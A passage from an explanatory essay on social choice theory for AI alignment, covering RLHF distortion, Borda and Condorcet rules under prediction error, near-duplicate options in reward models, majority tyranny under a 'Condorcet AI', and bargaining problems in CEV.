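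The loss can be much greater when the AI can't choose freely among the options. Developers usually keep a language model close to its original behaviour while they train it on human comparisons. Gölz and colleagues proved that the distortion of the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, can then grow exponentially with β. In their example, nearly all the comparisons involve a response that the language model hardly ever gives. Fitting those comparisons makes the reward model rank the two responses that the language model can actually choose in the wrong order, because those two are rarely compared with each other.

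*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, traces the exponential loss to this mismatch. If people compare the same mix of responses that the model gives, the distortion grows only in proportion to β. An AI choosing a world could make a similar mistake if people had mostly compared utopias but the AI could achieve only modest improvements on the present.

### Asking for more than a vote

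Asking each person for a second comparison can reveal things that no number of single comparisons could. Suppose half the people want a dam and half want a railway. If the same people want both, building both gives half the population everything and the other half nothing. If different people want each, everyone gets one of the two. One answer from each person can't distinguish these cases, but two answers can.

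This matters to anyone who cares about inequality as well as the total. Halpern and colleagues compare an outcome that gives everyone a utility of 2 with one that gives half the people 3 and the other half 1. The totals are equal, but multiplying the utilities favours the equal outcome (2 × 2 = 4, against 3 × 1 = 3 for each pair of people). An AI that valued equality would need this information, but one following Harsanyi's theorem would not, because it would be indifferent between the two outcomes.

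Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries*, prove that one comparison per person can identify the option with the highest average utility but not how unequal people's utilities are. Two comparisons per person can identify the whole distribution of preferences, and so can one question per person about whether they strongly prefer one option. They assume that each person's utility is a weighted sum of features, as in the food charity's models, and that the AI can ask about differences in any direction.

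One answer from each person can be enough to rank options by average utility. Suppose the AI asks each person to choose between two random options and records how the chosen option's features differ from the rejected one's. Someone who cares mainly about income will usually choose the option with more income, whatever else differs. If the questions cover every direction equally, the average of the recorded differences points in the same direction as the average of everyone's weights. The AI needs only that direction for the ranking.

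This result is consistent with the limit that Gölz and colleagues proved, because Ge and colleagues scale every person's list of weights to the same length. Nobody can then care more overall than anyone else, which rules out the passionate minority in Gölz and colleagues' example. The scaling assumes a common unit for comparing strength of preference between people, which their answers don't provide.

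Asking people to choose the best of three options adds information that pairwise choices don't provide. Suppose people's utilities for a dam and a slightly different dam always rise and fall together, while their utilities for a park vary independently. Every pair could split 50–50, but when all three are on offer, the park gets about half the votes and each dam about a quarter. If all three utilities varied independently and to the same extent, each option would get a third.

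Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Correlated Reward Models*, prove that an AI can learn how utilities for different options vary together, up to an overall scale, from choices among three options but not from choices between two. This helps it predict a person's other preferences from the ones it has seen. But the result assumes that utilities follow a multivariate normal distribution, which rules out any conflict between strength of preference and majority rule. The difference in utility between any two options then follows a symmetric bell curve, with the same mean and median, so the option that most people prefer always has the higher average utility.

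The time people take to answer is more direct evidence of how strong their preferences are. Echenique and colleagues use the drift-diffusion model, a standard account of quick decisions in psychology. While a person decides, the balance of evidence in her mind moves at random but drifts towards the option she prefers, at a speed v that equals her strength of preference. She chooses when the balance reaches a threshold b on either side, so a strong preference usually produces a quick answer. *Time will tell* (2018) had already shown that response times can reveal which option a person prefers without assuming anything about the shape of the noise in her choices.

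Echenique and colleagues estimate the average strength of preference for A over B by counting each vote for A as +1 and each vote for B as −1, multiplying each by a weight that is larger for faster answers, and averaging the results. They prove that this estimate approaches the true average as more people answer, even if each person answers only once and nobody knows b in advance. In theory this lowers the distortion to 1, which means no loss. In the 60–40 example where the minority cares more, the B voters would answer faster, and their extra weight would reverse the result.

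The researchers tested the method on 98 people's choices between a smaller sum of money today and a larger one later. They compared its estimate of the group's average priorities with an average built from each person's full record, on a scale where 1 means the two point in exactly the same direction. With 5,000 answers, the method scored about 0.998, while the usual method, which ignores response times, levelled off at 0.993–0.994. The improvement was consistent but small, because the usual method already scored close to 1.

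The proof requires everyone to have the same threshold, b. Suppose Ann and Bill have equally strong preferences (v = 1), but Bill is more cautious, so his threshold is 2 and Ann's is 1. The average decision time in this model is (b/v) × tanh(bv), so Bill takes about two and a half times as long as Ann. An AI that assumed a shared threshold would mistake his caution for indifference. Echenique and colleagues show that if thresholds vary, their estimate of b converges to the lowest threshold in the population, and that one answer per person isn't enough to correct this error. They suggest estimating a separate threshold for each group of people likely to be similar.

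An AI that timed many of Bill's decisions could work out his threshold. But the model measures drift relative to the random noise in a person's deliberation. If Bill's thinking were twice as noisy as Ann's, the same strength of feeling would give him half her score. The unit would then depend on how his brain makes decisions, as it did in the proposal to use firing rates. Wei Dai's objection would apply again, because a noisier brain is no reason to give Bill less say over the world.

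## Choosing a voting rule for predicted votes

Predicted rankings contain errors, so an AI that combines them needs a voting rule that gives the same result on the predictions as on people's true rankings. In 2019, Kahng and colleagues, who worked on the food charity's system, proved that the Borda count is reliable when the options' scores are far enough apart, and that every rule in a large family of majority-following rules can fail. This makes the choice difficult for an AI meant to find out what most people prefer, because the Borda count can reject a Condorcet winner, as it did in the valley.

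### Turning accuracy into noise

Kahng and colleagues treat each predicted ranking as a noisy copy of that person's true ranking. They describe the noise with a model that C. L. Mallows published in 1957, in which the probability of a predicted ranking is

φ^d / Z.

Here d is the number of pairs of options that the prediction puts in the wrong order, φ is the noise level, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. If φ is close to 0, the predictions are almost always right, and if it is 1, every ranking is equally likely.

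Suppose φ is 0.1 and a woman ranks the dam first, the park second and the farms third. The AI predicts her whole ranking correctly 82% of the time. It orders the dam and the park correctly 91% of the time, and the dam and the farms 98% of the time, because it is less likely to swap options that are further apart in her ranking.

The food charity's models predicted about 90% of comparisons correctly. If all those comparisons had been between neighbours in a person's ranking, the accuracy would equal 1/(1 + φ), so φ would be 1/9. But the models would then almost never confuse two recipients 30 places apart, which Kahng and colleagues thought too optimistic. They assume instead that a typical test question is as hard as comparing a person's first choice with her κ-th choice, which gives

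accuracy = κ/(1 − φ^κ) − (κ − 1)/(1 − φ^(κ−1)).

If κ is 10, an accuracy of 90% implies a φ of about 0.71, and the AI puts neighbours in the right order only 58% of the time. So we can infer little about the noise from a high accuracy score unless we also know how hard the questions were. Two options picked at random from a long list are usually far apart and so easy to compare.

### What the Borda count can withstand

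The theorem about the Borda count concerns average scores, meaning an option's Borda points divided by the number of people, n. Suppose the true averages of two options differ by at least 2s. For any accuracy above 50% and any positive ε, there is a constant T such that, if s is at least T × κ × log κ, the predicted scores put the two options in the right order with a probability of at least

1 − ε^n.

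With ε = ½ and the charity's 23 voters, the chance of a mistake would be less than one in eight million. Large errors are rare in any one ranking, and moving an average enough to cause a mistake would take large errors in many rankings at once. The gap the theorem requires doesn't depend on the number of options.

The required gap depends on κ, which limits what the theorem can guarantee about possible worlds. Two worlds picked at random from a ranking of 1,048,576 would be about 350,000 places apart on average. If the AI's accuracy were measured on such easy comparisons, κ would be so large that the required gap would exceed the length of the ranking, and the theorem would guarantee nothing even at 90% accuracy.

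In simulations with 100 people and 40 options, Kahng and colleagues measured how often errors made two options swap places in the Borda ranking. When people's true rankings were variations on a common one, no pair ever swapped at noise levels of 0.3 or below. More noise caused more swaps, but the risk of a swap fell quickly as the gap between the true scores grew. The same was true when they split the population between opposite rankings. They didn't simulate any majority rules.

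### How small errors can reverse a majority

Sometimes the majority relation puts all the options in a single order, without ties or cycles. A voting rule is pairwise-majority consistent if it always returns that order when there is one. Two examples are ranked pairs and the Copeland rule, which ranks options by how many majority contests they win.

Kahng and colleagues prove that every such rule can fail at any noise level above zero, if there are at least three options and enough people. Their proof uses the same two rankings as the valley example. Suppose 520 people rank the dam first, the park second and the farms third, while 480 rank the park first, the farms second and the dam third. The table shows the average result of predicting their rankings with φ at 0.1.

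| | True rankings | Predicted rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Dam against park | 520–480 | 481–519 |
| Dam against farms | 520–480 | 555–445 |
| Park against farms | 1,000–0 | 909–91 |
| Borda points for the dam | 1,040 | 1,036 |
| Borda points for the park | 1,480 | 1,428 |
| Borda points for the farms | 480 | 536 |

The AI gets 93% of all the comparisons right, but its errors favour the park. Dam supporters rank the park just below the dam, so the AI wrongly predicts that about 47 of them prefer the park. Park supporters rank the farms between the park and the dam, so the AI makes the opposite mistake for only about eight of them. It would find the true majority for the dam about three times in a thousand, and even less often with more people.

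The problem is smaller when predictions are very accurate. At this noise level, the errors can reverse a dam majority of up to 54%, but if the AI got neighbours right 99% of the time, they could reverse only majorities of up to about 50.5%. The correction for known error rates described earlier could also help, but only if the errors followed the Mallows model.

The Borda count selects the park from both the true and the predicted rankings, so the prediction errors don't change its result. But the same 52% of people prefer the dam to both the park and the farms, so the park is the wrong answer to the question of what most people prefer. Rules that would correctly select the dam from the true rankings give a wrong answer here because of the errors. Maximal lotteries don't avoid this problem, because they always choose a Condorcet winner, and in the predicted rankings that is the park.

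Someone could defend the park as the better compromise, since nobody ranks it last. Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda count as favouring broad acceptability, and mention the criticism that this helps bland options beat distinctive ones. But preferring compromise is a reason to reject majority rule, and doesn't make the Borda count a better way to find what the majority prefers.

Majority rules may also do well in ordinary elections. *A Quantitative and Qualitative Analysis of the Robustness of (Real-World) Election Winners* (2022) compares five rules in simulated elections with 10 candidates and 100 voters. The Copeland rule and the Borda count were the most robust to random changes in the votes, well ahead of plurality and instant runoff. So the theorem shows that the Copeland rule can fail badly, but not that it usually does.

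An AI could also use the Borda count to draw up a shortlist. A Condorcet winner gets more than half the votes in every contest, so its true Borda score is always above average. In the example, the average is 1,000 points. The AI could drop the farms, which have only 536 predicted points, and ask people to choose between the dam and the park. The dam would win that vote 520 to 480. But with a million worlds, a great many would have above-average scores. If the AI kept narrowing the list using predictions alone, it would eventually have to predict the close votes that it gets wrong.

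### When people's errors are linked

The proofs of both theorems assume that the AI's errors about different people are independent. For the Borda count, Kahng and colleagues multiply the chances of large errors across people, which is why the risk shrinks so fast. But as an earlier section explained, language models make shared errors, which don't cancel out.

Suppose φ is 0.5 and the true average scores of two worlds differ by ten points. Under the Mallows model, the chance that an error moves a given world up one person's ranking by at least five places is at most φ^5/(1 − φ), or 6.25%. The same limit applies to moving it down. If every person's ranking contained the same error, the argument would show only that the chance of putting the two worlds in the wrong order was at most 12.5%, whether there was one person or eight billion.

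Shared errors can also help the majority rules. In the example with 1,000 people, suppose the AI confuses the dam and the park either for all the dam supporters or for none of them. It still makes this mistake 9% of the time, but it finds the true majority the other 91% of the time, instead of 0.3% of the time. The theorems therefore don't show which rule is safer when errors are shared, because that depends on which worlds the errors favour.

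Those errors can depend on how the AI models people. When Qi and colleagues removed education from the voter profiles they gave Claude, its largest error for any education group fell by 64%. Removing race increased the average error across racial groups by more than 40%. Neither change reduced accuracy on individual votes, so a designer who checked only that accuracy would miss both effects.

*Fair Voting Methods as a Catalyst for Democratic Resilience* (2025) tests how well voting rules withstand the errors of real AI systems. Researchers built more than 50,000 simulated voters to stand in for people who abstained, in 363 scenarios covering national elections and participatory budgeting, in which residents vote on local projects. Voting methods designed to be fair were less affected by the AI's biases and inconsistencies than the standard majority method. This supports the idea that the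 choice of rule matters, although the AI in the proposal has to choose one world, whereas a budget can fund several projects.

### What reward models already compute

Developers who train AI on human comparisons already use a voting rule, whether or not they mean to. The usual reward model follows the Bradley–Terry model, which is the Boltzmann formula for two options. It gives each option x a score r(x) and predicts that the share of people who prefer x to z is S(r(x) − r(z)), where S(t) = 1/(1 + e^−t).

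Suppose each option can have any score, and the data cover every pair equally. Write P(x ≻ z) for the true share of people who prefer x to z. Training minimises the sum of −P(x ≻ z) × ln S(r(x) − r(z)) over all ordered pairs. At the minimum, a small change in r(x) makes no difference to the total, so the derivative is zero, which gives

Σ P(x ≻ z) = Σ S(r(x) − r(z)),

where both sums cover every other option z. The left side is x's average Borda score. If we add ½ to each side, to count x against itself as a tie, the right side becomes the same increasing function of r(x) for every option. An option with a higher Borda score must therefore have a higher r.

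Halpern and colleagues trace the equation to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on tournament results. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) applies the result to training language models.

In the original valley, with three dam supporters and two park supporters, the fitted scores are 1.55 for the park, 1.24 for the dam and 0 for the farms. The reward model would predict that 58% of people prefer the park to the dam, but 60% prefer the dam. More data wouldn't correct this, because no single set of scores can match all three vote shares. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) uses the same pattern of votes, with colours as the options, to argue for replacing this kind of training with maximal lotteries.

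Developers can get a different rule by changing the data to record only the majority winner of each pair, which makes every P(x ≻ z) either 1 or 0. The left side of the equation then counts how many majority contests x wins, so the reward model ranks options by the Copeland rule. In the valley, this rule would put the dam first. The score of a world that won every contest would grow without limit, so developers add a small penalty for large scores, which doesn't change the order. Halpern and colleagues note that many developers already replace people's answers with a majority vote, treating disagreement as noise.

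In *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) show that reward training can select a Condorcet winner under what they consider mild assumptions. According to *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026), one assumption is that a single person labels each comparison. The recorded "majority" for a pair is then one person's answer. In the valley, a randomly chosen person would have a 40% chance of preferring the park to the dam, so agreement with the labels wouldn't ensure agreement with the population's majority.

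Developers could also change the loss function, which sets the penalties during training. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) describes loss functions that approximate the Copeland rule, and mixtures that fall between two voting rules. It also reviews experiments in which neural networks learned to imitate a voting rule's results accurately but often broke the rule's basic principles on unfamiliar kinds of votes. An AI that learned its voting rule from examples might therefore not follow that rule when comparing very unfamiliar worlds.

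Siththaranjan and colleagues' method estimates a range of possible scores for each response, which can reveal disagreement that a single score hides. They tested it on data in which some people had judged how helpful a response was and others had judged whether it avoided harm. The method detected the conflict without using any information about which standard each person had applied. An AI could use such a warning to decide which comparisons to put to a real vote, but it couldn't infer from the warning which side was larger.

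All these results assume that the reward model can give each option its own score. A model that scores options by their features may rank them differently, and can even contradict a unanimous preference, as an earlier section showed.

### Near-duplicate worlds

On each ballot, the Borda count gives an option one point for every option ranked below it, so the result can depend on how many similar options are on the list. Suppose 90 people in 100 prefer a dam to a park. The AI then adds nine more versions of the park, each with one bench fewer than the last, and everyone slightly prefers more benches. The 90 dam supporters rank the dam first and the other 10 people rank it last, so it gets 90 × 10 = 900 points. The original park comes second on 90 ballots and first on 10, so it gets 90 × 9 + 10 × 10 = 910 points and wins.

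Nobody has changed their mind about the dam or the original park, and none of the added parks is anyone's first choice. With 1,048,576 worlds, the same arrangement could overturn a majority of 99.9999%.

Adding inferior parks can't change the winner under a rule that always chooses the Condorcet winner, because the dam still beats every park by 90 to 10. But adding similar options can change the winner under the Copeland rule when there is a cycle. In the valley cycle, each world wins one contest. If the AI lists two indistinguishable versions of the farms, the park, which beats the farms, wins two contests and comes first. Halpern and colleagues report that exact copies don't affect maximal lotteries in this way, but that near-copies can, no matter how similar they are.

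In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025), Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang prove that standard reward training is also sensitive to near-duplicates. In one experiment, they asked GPT-4o mini to write descriptions of Paris and to play three kinds of reader, who differed in how much they cared about food, art and romance. A reward model trained on the original comparisons scored descriptions about romance highest. When they added near-duplicates, descriptions about art scored highest. They built the example to show the problem and don't claim to know how often it happens in practice.

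Their repair gives less weight to options that resemble others. They represent each option as a point in a space of possible options, and its weight is the share of that space that lies closer to it than to any other option on the list. For example, options at three corners of a square, (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1), have weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. If we add a near-duplicate of (1, 1) at (0.9, 1), the two together have a weight of 0.42, little more than the original had alone. The training method multiplies the penalty for each comparison by the weights of both options, so it ranks options by a weighted Borda score,

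Σ w(z) × P(x ≻ z),

where w(z) is the weight of option z and x again counts as tied with itself.

In the example with ten parks, suppose the dam has a weight of 0.5 and each park has 0.05. The dam scores 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.70. The original park scores 0.5 × 0.1 against the dam, 0.45 against the other nine parks and 0.025 against itself, for a total of 0.525, so the dam wins again. Procaccia and colleagues prove that adding a close enough copy hardly changes any score if people value similar options similarly. In the Paris experiment, adding near-duplicates made little difference to the weighted model's scores.

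### Deciding what counts as a separate world

An election has a fixed list of candidates, but an AI comparing possible worlds has to decide which differences to record. Four yes-or-no details that apply only to parks, such as whether there is a pond, would turn one park option into 16. Under the ordinary Borda count, the extra options could overturn the 90% majority for the dam. An AI could deliberately get the park chosen this way while predicting everyone's preferences accurately. It could also happen by accident, if the AI had more information about parks and so described them in more detail.

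The weighted repair helps only if therule measures similarity well. Halpern and colleagues point out that its guarantee depends on how designers represent the options, how they measure the distance between them, and what space of options they use. Two worlds might be physically almost identical except that one bans a religion, and few people would call them duplicates. Two others might differ only in the arrangement of distant stars, which hardly anyone would care about. So the distances should reflect what matters to people, which the AI would have to infer from the same uncertain evidence it uses to infer their preferences.

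The scores also depend on which worlds the space includes. Most physically possible arrangements of matter contain no life. If the space included all of them, the lifeless worlds on the list might have nearly all the weight. A world's score would then depend almost entirely on how many people preferred it to a lifeless one, so most of the worlds that people might want would score almost the same.

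One advantage of the simplest form of the proposal is that a majority vote between two worlds doesn't depend on what else is on the list. The Mallows model obscures this because it treats two options as easier to compare the further apart they are in a person's ranking. With φ at 0.5 and only the dam, the park and the farms on the list, prediction errors could reverse a majority of up to 61% for the dam. Adding nine slightly worse parks raises that figure to almost 75%, because they push the dam further down the park supporters' rankings and make the AI less likely to mispredict those supporters' votes.

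But describing more parks wouldn't really help an AI predict whether someone prefers the original park to the dam, so the model is a poor guide to errors when the list contains many similar options.

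## When the majority wants to harm the minority

Even if an AI found a world that a majority preferred to every other, that world could be terrible for everyone else. Thomas Cederborg, who coined the term "Condorcet AI", makes this argument in *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*. Suppose 51% of people agree about everything, and they think it would be slightly better, other things being equal, if the other 49% suffered as much as possible. A world with that suffering is the majority's first choice, so it beats every alternative and is the Condorcet winner. An AI that always chooses the Condorcet winner would have to create it.

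Because a majority vote ignores strength of feeling, this happens however little the majority gains and however much the minority suffers. Letting the AI choose among lotteries over worlds wouldn't help either. The majority's favourite lottery is the one that makes its favourite world certain, and that wins by 51 to 49. (A maximal lottery would choose the same world.)

### What holds a majority back

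The Condorcet criterion comes from the theory of elections, where people choose other people to hold offices with limited powers. Cederborg points out that nobody in ordinary politics can suddenly start oppressing 49% of the population without loss or risk. A government that tried might face strikes, disobedient officials or a civil war, so a majority that only slightly wants to hurt the minority won't vote for it.

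In ordinary politics, the majority can either live in peace with the minority or persecute it and face a civil war, and it prefers peace. A very powerful AI could add a third option, persecution without a civil war. It wouldn't need soldiers or officials who might refuse orders, and the minority couldn't resist it. The majority could then choose persecution even if nobody's preferences had changed.

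### How unlikely the majority has to be

If a majority share a first choice, that world is the Condorcet winner, whatever they think of the rest. And if a majority would always prefer a little extra suffering for the minority, no humane world can be the Condorcet winner, because the same world with the suffering added would beat it. Neither case requires 51% of eight billion people to agree about everything, which would be hard to believe.

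However, the majority has to want the harm. If 51% of people don't care what happens to the other 49%, the 49% vote against persecution and nobody votes for it, so it loses. Cederborg replies that hostile wishes are common, citing the belief that heretics deserve eternal torture in hell. But people with such beliefs disagree about who the heretics are, and persecution would win only if a majority agreed on the victims.

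If different people hate different groups, there usually wouldn't be a Condorcet winner. Suppose 30 people in 100 want to harm one small group and 30 others want to harm another. Each of these 60 would mildly prefer to spare the group they don't hate, and the remaining 40 people oppose all harm. Harming both groups beats harming neither by 60 to 40. Harming neither beats harming only one by 70 to 30, and harming only one beats harming both by the same margin. This is a cycle, so what happens to the two groups depends on how the AI deals with cycles.

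A majority can also do great harm without any cruelty. If 100 people have one unit of wealth each, a group of 51 could take everything, leaving its members with 1.96 units each and the other 49 people with nothing. If the members are loyal and want equal shares within the group, this division is the Condorcet winner. If each member cares only about her own share, the cycles described earlier return. Group loyalty is much more common than a wish to see half of humanity suffer, so this kind of taking may be the more realistic danger.

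Idealising people's preferences, as CEV would, might remove some of the hostility. Arbital gives the example of someone who wants revenge on the Capulet family but would drop the idea after a long talk about how revenge affects civilisations. But Cederborg suggests that idealisation could make solid majorities more likely, if many people want to share the majority's values.

Some people also doubt that anyone would build such an AI. A commenter on Cederborg's post expects the first very capable systems to follow their developers' instructions. Cederborg replies that someone could later use an obedient AI to build one that follows everybody. His earlier post, *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, mentions a tweet in which Elon Musk advocated a "majority vote AI".

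The exact profile in the argument is therefore very unlikely, but milder versions are not. Majority rule by itself prevents none of them, so the minority's safety would depend entirely on what the majority wanted when the AI made a permanent choice.

### Whether a majority's wish is a reason

Most people would deny that a majority's preference has moral authority just because a majority holds it, if the preference is cruel enough. As Arbital puts it, human beings wanting to murder people wouldn't seem to make murder right. Someone who argues that an AI built to follow most people should harm the minority if most people really want it to is assuming that majority preferences do have this authority.

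In 1962 the philosopher Richard Wollheim described a puzzle about what a vote settles. A citizen thinks policy A is best, and also thinks the majority's choice should prevail. The majority chooses B. She now seems to believe both that A should happen and that B should. The usual solution is to separate the question of which policy is best from the question of who should decide. Losing the vote gives her a reason to accept B, but not to think it is better. That reason depends on things like her equal say in the vote, her chance to win the next one and the limits on what the winners can do to her. The 49% in Cederborg's example would have an equal say, but no chance to win a later vote and no limits on what the majority could do to them.

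Cederborg goes further and denies that there is any group whose will the AI could carry out. A person exists before anyone models her, so she can object that the model is wrong, but humanity has no single will until someone chooses a rule for combining people's wishes. Different rules give groups that want completely different things. He compares a group and its members to a man called Gregg and his cells. If Gregg wants to move his mind into a computer and leave no living body behind, helping him will kill all his cells, even if nobody has misunderstood him. Similarly, doing what a group wants may be very bad for the people in it.

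The comparison isn't perfect, because cells have no wishes and contribute nothing to Gregg's wishes, whereas members of a majority get something they want. The comparison fits the outvoted minority much better. If Cederborg is right, the designers can't defend a cruel result by saying that the AI discovered what humanity wants, because they chose the rule that turned people's wishes into that answer.

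### Averaging people's priorities

A designer might hope to protect minorities by averaging people's priorities instead of counting votes, as the merged Moral Machine model did. Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023) tested this idea in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* on a population of two groups, where the minority makes up a share α. Everyone in a group gives the same weights to the options' features. Each person's list of weights has length 1, so nobody cares more overall than anyone else. The AI averages everyone's weights and uses the result to choose between random pairs of options, whose features are spread evenly in every direction.

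Only the pairs on which the groups disagree matter here. If the angle between the two groups' weights is θ, the averaged weights lie at an angle φ from the majority's, where

tan φ = α sin θ / (1 − α + α cos θ),

and the minority wins a share φ/θ of the disputes. An angle of 90° means that the groups' priorities are unrelated, and 180° means that they are exact opposites.

| Angle between the groups' priorities | How often the groups disagree | Disputes a 20% minority wins | Disputes a 40% minority wins |
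|---|---|---|---|
| 60° | 33% | 18% | 39% |
| 90° | 50% | 16% | 37% |
| 120° | 67% | 12% | 34% |
| 150° | 83% | 6% | 26% |
| 170° | 94% | 2% | 11% |

The minority always wins less than its share of the population, and the gap grows as the groups move further apart. So averaging does better than majority voting, under which the minority would lose every dispute, but it protects the minority least when the two groups disagree most. (The angular mean, described earlier, corrects this over a long run of decisions.)

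These figures assume that everyone reports their priorities honestly. Feffer and colleagues also model reporting as a game in which each group tries to pull the average towards what it really wants. They prove that the majority can always cancel out the minority's reports. Suppose 60 people care only about income and 40 only about landscape. The honest average gives income a weight of 0.6 and landscape 0.4, and the landscape group wins 37% of disputes. The income group could instead pretend to dislike landscape by reporting weights of about 0.75 for income and −0.67 for landscape. The average is then about 0.45 for income and zero for landscape, so only income counts, as the income group wanted. The landscape group can't improve on its honest report, because it has already put all its weight on landscape.

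Neither group now gains by changing its report, so this is a pure-strategy equilibrium. Feffer and colleagues prove that the majority wins every dispute in every such equilibrium. They also argue informally that the members of a group don't need to coordinate, as long as they know the group sizes and where the average points. When the groups are close in size and nearly opposed, no pure-strategy equilibrium exists. For a 40% minority, this happens once the angle reaches about 138°, and the two sides could then keep changing their reports forever.

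Feffer and colleagues modelled two groups, each with members who all agree, to isolate what averaging does. Real populations have more groups and disagreement within them, and the researchers expect the problems to persist in these more complicated cases. They also considered taking the median of each weight instead of the mean. In their two-group setting, using the median removes the incentive to lie, but the majority then wins every dispute even when everyone is honest.

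### Giving everyone a chance to decide

The AI could instead pick one person at random and follow her preferences. Feffer and colleagues note that nobody then has a reason to lie about their preferences, and that the minority wins disputes in proportion to its size. Allan Gibbard, who analysed such rules in the 1970s, called them unattractive because they leave too much to chance. This is a serious fault when the AI makes only one choice, because the minority in Cederborg's example would face a 51% chance of getting the worst world for them.

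The draw becomes more useful if people can make a deal before it happens. Suppose the two groups value three worlds as follows.

| World | Each majority member | Each minority member |
|---|---|---|
| The minority suffers | 10 | −1,000 |
| The majority's wishes count for nothing | 0 | 10 |
| A compromise | 9 | 9 |

Without a deal, each person would choose her own favourite if picked, so a majority member can expect 0.51 × 10 = 5.1 units and a minority member about −505. Both do better if everyone promises to choose the compromise. The majority agrees not to persecute the minority because it is no longer certain of winning. Even a large majority has to offer something to a small minority, and a bigger minority can demand more.

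The most recently published version of CEV uses this idea. In 2009 Nick Bostrom suggested that a person unsure which moral theory is right could imagine a parliament in which delegates for each theory bargain. In 2016 Arbital proposed using the same procedure for people, with a delegate for every human negotiating over what the AI should do. The delegates assume that a randomly drawn vote will decide, but the AI never holds the draw.

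In *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, Cederborg showed that this gives extra power to anyone who wants to hurt others. Moral theories seldom want to harm one another, so the flaw hardly matters in Bostrom's original use. Among billions of people, some certainly will. Yudkowsky accepted the objection in a note added to the Arbital page in 2023, which gives an example. Suppose 1% of people sincerely want to create a hell for everyone else. The other 99% value heaven at +1, hell at −100 and an empty future at 0. Without a deal, each of them expects

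0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01.

That is worse than nothing, so the 99% would let the 1% have the entire future as long as they used it for something harmless.

Fanatics who aren't satisfied with resources could get even more. Suppose they value a maximum punishment for heretics at 100, a lesser punishment at 10 and heaven for everyone at 0. The heretics value these at −10,000, −50 and +1. If the fanatics are 1% of the population, they expect 1 unit without a deal, so they would accept the lesser punishment for certain. The heretics expect about −99 without a deal, so they would accept it too. Everyone would then vote for a world that 99% of people consider far worse than heaven. If the fanatics had wanted something milder, they would have had less bargaining power.

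Bluffing wouldn't work, because the delegates represent people's real wishes. The threatened outcome also has to be bad enough to make up for its low probability. If hell were only as bad as heaven is good, a hostile 1% of people could extract no more than 2% of heaven's value from everyone else. To take the whole future, a single person among eight billion would need a hell about eight billion times as bad as heaven is good. Nobody knows whether worlds that bad are possible, but a superintelligent AI would be well placed to find them.

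Yudkowsky concluded that the negotiation shouldn't start from a random dictator. But Cederborg points out that if the designers simply remove that starting point, a solid majority of 51% can once again do whatever it likes to everyone else.

### Making nobody worse off

The designers could keep the lottery and let delegates vote only for actions that make nobody worse off. This would rule out hell, because the people in it would be worse off. According to Cederborg, it would also rule out everything else, because among billions of people, every action by a powerful AI is bad for somebody. If the AI cured a disease, for example, a man who wanted others to suffer would count the cure as a loss.

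Cederborg says that even doing nothing would leave someone worse off, but that depends on the comparison. If "worse off" means worse off than today, inaction fails the test, because some people will fall ill whom the AI could have helped. If it means worse off than if the AI had done nothing, inaction passes by definition, and probably nothing else does. So a rule against leaving anyone worse off permits either no option at all, not even inaction, or only a useless AI.

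It also lets every person veto any change, including those that don't affect her. We could keep the rule but ignore some objections, such as those of the man who resents the cure. But then we would have to decide which of a person's preferences entitle her to a say, which is a question about rights.

### Rights and other people's private lives

*The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (Sen 1970) begins with a common complaint that majority decision is illiberal. If you want pink walls, society should let you have them even if most people would prefer them white. The same goes for whether you sleep on your back or your belly. An AI could respect such choices by letting each person decide between any two worlds that differ only in her private life. It could treat freedom from torture the same way.

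Sen proved that even very limited rights of this kind can conflict with unanimous preferences. In his example, two people called Prude and Lewd disagree about a controversial book that only one of them can read. Stanford's textbook gives their rankings.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | Nobody reads it | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it |
| Lewd | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it | Nobody reads it |

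Prude would most like nobody to read the book, but would rather read it himself than let Lewd enjoy it. Lewd would like to read it, but would like even more to make Prude read it. Each has the right to choose between reading the book and nobody reading it, so "nobody" must beat "Prude", and "Lewd" must beat "nobody". But both prefer "Prude" to "Lewd". The three comparisons form a cycle, so whichever world the AI chooses, it either overrides someone's right or rejects a world that both prefer.

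Knowing how strongly Prude and Lewd feel wouldn't help. In his Nobel lecture, Sen (1999) contrasts this problem with Arrow's impossibility result, which we can avoid by comparing how strongly people feel. Prude has a claim to decide what he reads because it's his own life, even if Lewd cares more about it. Sen would let each principle limit the other, and ask people what trade-offs between them they would accept. Lewd might say, for instance, that his wish about Prude's reading shouldn't count. People could also trade their rights. Prude could promise to read the book if Lewd promised not to, and both would prefer that to the world in which Lewd reads it.

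The paradox is a smaller problem for rights than it first appears. It arises because the two people care about each other's private lives. If the AI protects their rights and lets Lewd read the book, both miss out on an outcome they wanted partly for nosy reasons. That loss seems small compared with the benefit of a rule that would also stop 51% of people from tormenting the rest. Still, the paradox means that an AI can't promise both to respect rights and always to follow a unanimous preference.

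Sen distinguishes between getting what we would choose in our private lives and controlling the choice ourselves. An AI that painted every wall the colour its owner would have picked would give people what they would choose, but not control over the choice. The philosopher Philip Pettit also thinks freedom requires more than a good outcome. On his republican account, a person isn't free if others could interfere with her at will, even if they never do. By that standard, the minority under a Condorcet AI would be unfree even if the majority were kind. *The impossibility of a Paretian republican?* shows that this kind of freedom also leads to a version of Sen's paradox, and argues that restricting the preferences people may have isn't an easy solution.

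In *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, Cederborg proposes that the AI ignore any preference about a particular person, such as a man called Steve, unless it reflects concern for Steve's well-being or Steve approves of counting it. The fanatics' wish to punish Steve would then have no effect, so they would have nothing to bargain with.

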